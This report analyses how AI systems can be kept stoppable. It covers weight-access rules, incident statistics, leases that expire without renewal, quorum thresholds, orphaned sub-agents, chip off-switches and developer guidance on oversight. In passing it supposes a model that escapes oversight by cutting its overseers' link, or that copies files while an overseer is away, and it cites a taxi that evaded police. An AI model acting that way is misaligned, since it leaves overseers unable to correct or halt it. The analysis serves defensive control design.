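The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. A two-person rule suits access to the weights because theft is irreversible and a delay usually does little harm. Anthropic (2026) still displays a plan from October 2024 that would end standing access to the weights. An employee who needs them would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and as limited as possible. Anthropic described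 the plan as non-binding, but when it activated stronger protections in May 2025, it said they included two-party authorisation for access to weights.

If no approver is available, the weights stay locked. That default is safe as long as nobody needs access to the weights to stop the model. Engineers can usually cut off users or switch off servers without opening the weights, but they might need access to the locked system to delete a stolen copy's credentials or to move the weights off servers that an attacker controls. A company should therefore check that its emergency stop doesn't require the same two-person approval, because a rule meant to prevent theft could otherwise lock out the engineers trying to stop the model.

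The two-person rule protects against one dishonest employee but not against an executive who can order both people to comply. For AI systems that can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers limit the ability of even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff to bypass the rules on internal use. Anthropic recommends this for the industry but doesn't commit to doing it unilaterally.

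### How often anyone stops a harmful system

These rules would matter less if people usually managed to stop harmful AI systems without them. Perez tested this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop questions about each incident. Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered the questions separately for the other 1,400. Perez fixed the rules for resolving their disagreements before applying them to the whole set, and decided the hard cases personally. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

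In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in the following ways:

- A company withdrew or suspended its own system in 76 cases.
- A regulator or another government body ordered a stop in 58.
- A court did so in 41.
- A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34.
- A technical cut-off inside the system worked in 32.

The 80% is not the chance that a dangerous system keeps running, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as "no stop" because the harm was over in a moment. So does a case in which a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall, although the mall withdrew its robots within days. The database also collects things that went wrong, so an overseer who stops a system before it does damage is unlikely to appear in it.

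In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. But because most answers were "nothing", Perez's statistics imply that even two coders choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, and changed five of them.

For an oversight quorum, the reasons the systems weren't stopped matter more than the number of incidents. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. This group probably includes any cases where overseers were out of reach, but the categories don't separate those from cases where overseers were present and unwilling. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified 506 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology.

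That result depends partly on Perez's decision to class deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, on the grounds that no law required anyone to remove them across borders. A reader who thinks the main problem is unreliable detection software would class many of them as technical instead. The models' answers also matched less often on whether a stop had been feasible, in about 60% of incidents.

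The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision:

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that don't act by themselves | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agents that act over several steps | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The last row provides very little evidence about whether the software agents that companies now use for office work and programming mainly need better off-switches. Of the 30 agents that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software. Perez also warns that the judgements about autonomy were among the least reliable. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

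### Laws that leave the details open

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks for governing AI, and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's. The count slightly understates how common such requirements are, because the forty include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has one. Counting those thirteen as one law would raise the share from 18% to 25%.

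Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the South Korean laws. The rest mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. None of the forty explains how several parties should coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

Under a California bill that failed in 2026, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying if a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, and could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed the case. If no moderator was available, the chatbot would have stayed silent. This would have prevented it from making things worse, but might also have left someone in distress without an answer for hours. The safety of such a default depends on what other help is available while the system is off.

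Stopping an AI agent completely can require several firms to act, even if the law requires only one person's decision, because different firms often control different parts of the agent. The developer runs the model, while the customer may use a cloud company's servers to run the program that calls it. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer shuts down the program instead, somebody can restart it elsewhere, and the model still serves everyone else. This is similar to the problem of the two overseers who could each switch off only one data centre, except that these firms may not know one another.

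The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's test agents, separated knowledge from authority in the same way. Hugging Face's security staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from or whom to call. OpenAI, which had authority over the agents, did not connect them with the attack until four days later.

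## What an AI system does when its overseers cannot be reached

If nobody with authority over an AI system can reach it, what happens next depends on the system's default on silence. Its designers have four main options:

- Carry on. The system keeps working as if its overseers were still there.
- Finish the current step and hold. It completes what it has begun, such as saving a file, and starts nothing new.
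- Move to a safe state. It follows a prepared sequence that leaves its surroundings stable, such as cooling a reactor or handing its work to people.
- Shut down. It stops at once.

Each of these is a bad choice for some system, as three invented examples show:

| System | Carry on | Finish the step and hold | Move to a safe state | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent that is updating a billing program | May put faulty changes into service | Usually harmless, because the work can wait | Restores the last working version, which may reopen a security hole it had just closed | May leave a database half converted |
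| A scheduler that assigns a hospital's nurses and operating theatres | Probably best for a few hours | New emergency patients get no slot | Hands the schedule to staff, if any are free to take it | Staff lose the schedule |
| A controller that runs a chemical plant | Fine if the controller is working properly | Valves stay where they are while the temperature rises | Cools the plant in a set order, at the cost of lost production | May cut off the cooling |

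A safe state is the best choice for the plant, but someone has to define it in advance. That is hard to do for an agent whose tasks might range from writing code to booking operating theatres. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can list everything such an agent might do, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Designers could instead set a default for each task rather than one for the whole agent.

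Stopping in the middle of a task is also harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) explains that an agent may be waiting for other programs to finish its requests, or may have given them credentials to act on its behalf. If the agent can't cancel a request, the paper recommends recording either how to compensate for the effects or a limited cleanup plan. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a separate design, likewise requires a rule for operations in progress when an agent loses its authority. In the system *L3M* (2026) describes, an operator can return an agent to an earlier point and restore the files it changed, but can't undo a web request it has already sent.

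When an AI agent carries on without its overseers, the harm depends on what it can do before they return. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It did much better in a second trial, with improved models, better oversight tools and another AI agent as its "CEO". But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Another AI may therefore be a poor substitute for an absent overseer. The loss was trivial, though, and a spending limit is one way to keep such losses small.

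What the system does by default when it loses contact with its overseers also determines who gains by cutting the link. If the system keeps running, someone who has hijacked it can escape oversight by disconnecting the overseers, and so can the system itself if it has harmful goals. If it shuts down, anyone who wants to disable a hospital's scheduling system only needs to cut its connection to the overseers.

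### Permission that runs out

Designers can limit both dangers with a time-limited permission, which is authority to keep running that lapses unless overseers renew it. Engineers call it a lease. Suppose that a permission lasts 24 hours and the system asks for a new one every six:

1. At noon on Monday, an overseer signs a permission that expires at noon on Tuesday.
2. At 18:00 the system asks for a new one, and the overseer signs a permission that expires at 18:00 on Tuesday.
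3. At 20:00 the link fails. The system can't renew at midnight, so it continues on the permission it has and keeps trying.
4. If the link returns before 18:00 on Tuesday, the overseer can renew and the work continues. Otherwise the permission runs out, and the system holds, moves to a safe state or shuts down.

When a link fails, the latest permission is at most six hours old, so it has between 18 and 24 hours left. No outage under 18 hours stops the system, and every outage over 24 hours does. In between, the result depends on when the outage begins. A 20-hour outage stops the system only if the permission was already more than four hours old, which happens one time in three if outages are equally likely to start at any moment. For a permission that lasts T hours, a renewal every R hours and an outage of d hours, where d is between T − R and T:

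P(stop) = (d − (T − R)) / R

The system never runs for more than 24 hours without an overseer's approval, provided that the 24 hours start when the overseer signs and the system cannot set back the clock or alter the program that checks the expiry time. If the 24 hours started when the approval arrived, someone could extend the permission by delaying the message. The system also has to retry often after a missed renewal. If it tried only every six hours, an outage of just over 12 hours could make it miss three attempts, and the next would come at the moment of expiry.

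A shorter permission limits how long a faulty system can run, but makes shorter outages enough to stop a healthy one:

| Permission lasts | System asks every | Outages that never stop it | Longest run without approval | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | Under 6 days | 7 days | 365 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | Under 18 hours | 24 hours | 1,460 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | Under 3 hours | 4 hours | 8,760 |
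| 1 hour | 15 minutes | Under 45 minutes | 1 hour | 35,040 |

An outage of about six hours, like Facebook's in 2021, would stop a system with a four-hour permission but not one with a 24-hour permission. The value of the shorter permission depends on the cost of a needless stop. Suppose that a system loses contact for eight hours twice a year and that each needless stop costs $50,000. The system would run through both outages on a 24-hour permission, while a four-hour permission would stop it each time, costing $100,000 a year and preventing four or five hours of unsupervised running per outage. If the system goes dangerously wrong in one outage out of a hundred, the shorter permission pays for itself only if the earlier stop would prevent more than $5 million of damage.

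Permissions that expire quickly also tire the people who renew them. An overseer who had to renew one every 15 minutes would do so 96 times a day. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and they recommend capping each reviewer's workload. A computer could renew the permission automatically, but that would show only that the link worked, not that anyone had looked at the system.

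Designers can combine the two. A computer could renew a one-hour permission as long as the link works and a person has approved the system within the past 24 hours. The system would then stop within an hour of losing its link, or within a day if the link worked but nobody answered. American missile crews already have to answer a regular prompt, although a missed response transfers control instead of ending it.

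Overseers also need a rule for an agent that falls silent. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes that each agent send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a server. If an unreachable agent stays silent for a set period (the proposal recommends 24 hours), the server may treat it as offline. But if only the link has failed, the agent may still be working while the overseers' records show it as offline. If the agent's permission to work expired after 24 hours, the records would be correct, because the permission would have run out by the time the server listed the agent as offline.

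### When renewal needs a quorum

If a quorum must renew an AI system's permission to run, enough members to block the renewal can stop the system by refusing or by being absent. A higher threshold therefore makes the system easier to stop, and if renewal must be unanimous, one refusal or absence is enough. A higher threshold makes stopping harder when the quorum must instead vote to order a shutdown.

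Suppose that three overseers each answer 95% of the time, independently of one another, and that each 24-hour permission has three chances of renewal, after 6, 12 and 18 hours. The system stops if all three fail. The number of needless stops depends heavily on how long people are away:

| Needed to renew | Who can stop the system by refusing | Needless stops if absences affect one request at a time | Needless stops if absences last all day |
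|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Any one | 3 or 4 a year | About 52 a year |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | One in about 1,800 years | 2 or 3 a year |
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Practically none | One in about 22 years |

The figure of 1,800 years comes from multiplying three small chances of failure, which assumes that someone who is away at noon is no more likely than anyone else to be away at six. Someone on a long flight misses several requests in a row, and someone on holiday misses all of them, so the last column is more realistic. A threshold of one has a different weakness, because a single careless or corrupt overseer could keep the system running indefinitely.

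A 24-hour permission wouldn't have done much to stop the invented company's model from copying files during the head of safety's eleven-hour flight. Even if the other two members had refused to renew it, the permission would have had at least 18 hours left, so the plane would have landed before it expired. With a four-hour permission and hourly renewals, their refusal would have stopped the model in three to four hours.

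For this company, I think two of three is the right threshold for renewal. The two members on the ground could stop a dangerous model by refusing to renew, and could keep a safe one running during the flight. Under a three-of-three rule, every flight longer than four hours would stop the model, even if nothing was wrong with it. The company could still let one person order an immediate stop while the link worked, and rely on the expiry only when it didn't.

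ICANN's expiring signatures for the internet's naming system show that renewal by a quorum can work in practice. But overseers who find renewal difficult may lengthen the permission instead, as ICANN did during the pandemic.

### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping one agent may leave others running. A supervising agent can start sub-agents and give each part of a task. Reid and colleagues write that if someone then stops only the supervisor, the sub-agents can become orphans, which continue out of sight with nobody in charge of them.

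Reid and colleagues recommend three controls. An agent that is shutting down should tell its sub-agents to do the same. Each agent should have a time limit, so that it stops by itself if it is orphaned. The platform should limit how many sub-agents can run at once and the resources they can use, to contain the damage if the first two controls fail.

A shutdown order passed down a chain of agents stops them all only if every message arrives. Suppose an agent has ten sub-agents and each of those has ten more, so a complete shutdown takes 110 messages. If each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, everything stops only about 33% of the time, and on average two agents keep running. Sending three copies of each message would cut the chance of leaving any agent running to about one in 9,000, but only if the copies fail independently.

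L3M shuts down the most distant sub-agents first and works back to the supervisor, so each supervisor is still running and could check that its sub-agents have stopped. If a sub-agent didn't answer, a supervisor that waited for it would keep running too, so the procedure needs a timeout.

Time limits work without any messages, but only if a sub-agent's permission expires no later than its supervisor's. If every new agent received a fresh 24 hours, a supervisor could start a sub-agent in its last minute, and that sub-agent could do the same a day later, so ten generations would run for almost ten days on one approval. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar principle for authority in general, which should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. They also recommend that agents check their authority before every privileged action, not just at the start of a task, so that a withdrawal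 of permission takes effect partway through.

A company can test these controls before it relies on them. Reid and colleagues suggest making sub-agents unavailable, delaying their replies and corrupting their results to see whether the whole system contains the fault. Cutting the overseers' link during such a test would show whether the agents left without oversight stop on time.

### Off-switches built into chips

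A thief may be able to delete an expiry date set in software, so some researchers want the chips themselves to require permission to run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed doing this with firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The chip would work only if it had an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie estimated that existing chips with certain common security features might support this within a year, and noted that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have them. However, someone with physical access to the chip could defeat the scheme by tampering with the hardware.

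Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a stronger version for future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, and each block would control something essential, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero and the block prevents the operation it controls.
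2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number alone, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block prevents the operation again.

Chips in this design have to stop working when no signal arrives from the authoriser, because the authoriser has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to stolen chips in a shielded, disconnected building. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

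The allowance limits how much computing a chip can do, not how long it can run. If a licence covered one day of work at full speed, a chip running at a tenth of that speed could continue for ten days. This is a sensible limit on training a dangerous model, which takes an enormous amount of computing, but a weaker one on an agent copying files, which takes very little.

Petrie plans for lost connections by making each licence last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. But the allowance a licence gives a chip returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A storm that cut both the power and the network would therefore leave the chips unusable until a new licence arrived, even if they had received one that morning.

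The keys that sign the licences must be protected against both theft and loss, and these aims usually conflict. Petrie suggests requiring a quorum of independent parties, so that no single thief can issue licences, and keeping backups in several places, because the chips would be permanently useless if every key were destroyed. The cryptologists could repeat their election, but an authority that lost these keys would have to replace the chips.

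A security block also can't detect what the chip is being used for, so when the allowance runs out, the chip stops whether it is training a model or controlling a chemical plant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licences that would let governments pause AI development, mentions a severe slowdown as an alternative to a shutdown. Petrie suggests later versions could license particular models or tasks, which might allow different rules for different uses.

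The stronger design is still only a proposal. Petrie reports no prototype and expects that designing and making such chips would take years, and that replacing the older ones would take more years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that laws or a treaty would probably have to require manufacturers to include the feature.

### What developers tell their models

An expiry date enforced outside a model doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Developers also write guidance on how the model should treat its overseers, and this guidance covers situations that no timer can detect.

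*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It generally puts human oversight ahead of other ethical considerations, because training may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs. Claude should therefore not undermine properly authorised people who tell it to stop, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. Claude does not, however, have to do everything Anthropic asks.

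The constitution covers three kinds of trouble with overseers:

- If they are absent during a long task, Claude should look for ways to keep working that people can check and reverse, and should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step.
- If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.
- If there is strong evidence that they have been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. It still shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work or resist a shutdown.

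Becoming passive is a good default for a stolen coding agent, since thieves gain nothing from an agent that won't work. It also limits the harm from a false alarm, because an attacker who tricks Claude into believing its overseers have been compromised only gets it to stop working. But a plant controller that became passive could let the reactor overheat. An agent in that role would need a safe state that it could reach without orders from anyone.

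On 29 October 2026, OpenAI added a principle on oversight to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the principle belongs to the highest level of rules, which no instruction in a conversation can override. The models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. If they disagree, they should object through an authorised channel where one exists. The previous version already barred models from aiming to escape shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

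The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above those of the companies that build on its models, and those above the user's, when instructions conflict. Such a ranking is little help when two members of the same panel disagree. The simplest remedy is for a separate program to count the panel's signed votes, so the model never has to decide whose message represents the quorum. Until the vote is settled, the model should follow whichever instruction is easier to reverse.

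In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the spec's new section and notes that models should also report evidence of compromised oversight. Such a report is useful only if it reaches someone other than the compromised overseer, which it cannot do if the only channel leads to that overseer or if the link is down. Companies should therefore give their agents a second channel to a different person.

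Most of this principle concerns orders that an agent receives. An agent that hears nothing has to rely on its general guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement where instructions don't address a situation, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Prolonged silence seems to me one of those difficult cases, because the right response depends on the task.

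Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, and instructions alone don't ensure that a model will stop when told to.

### The lost-link rule for weapons

The US Defense Department has a more specific rule in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it last rewrote in 2023. The rule covers semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If communications weaken or fail, these weapons must not select and attack new targets by themselves.

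After the link fails, the weapon may still attack a target that the operator had already selected, but the rule prevents it from deciding to start a new attack. This is the same default as finishing the current step and holding. It has a serious drawback for a weapon, because the operator can't call off the attack if civilians approach the target after the link fails.

The directive also allows fully autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves. Most of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. They may still attack after losing the link, but they must complete the attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break it off or get further input from an operator. A coding agent could have a similar limit that let it keep editing a test copy while its overseers were away, but not the program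 that customers use.
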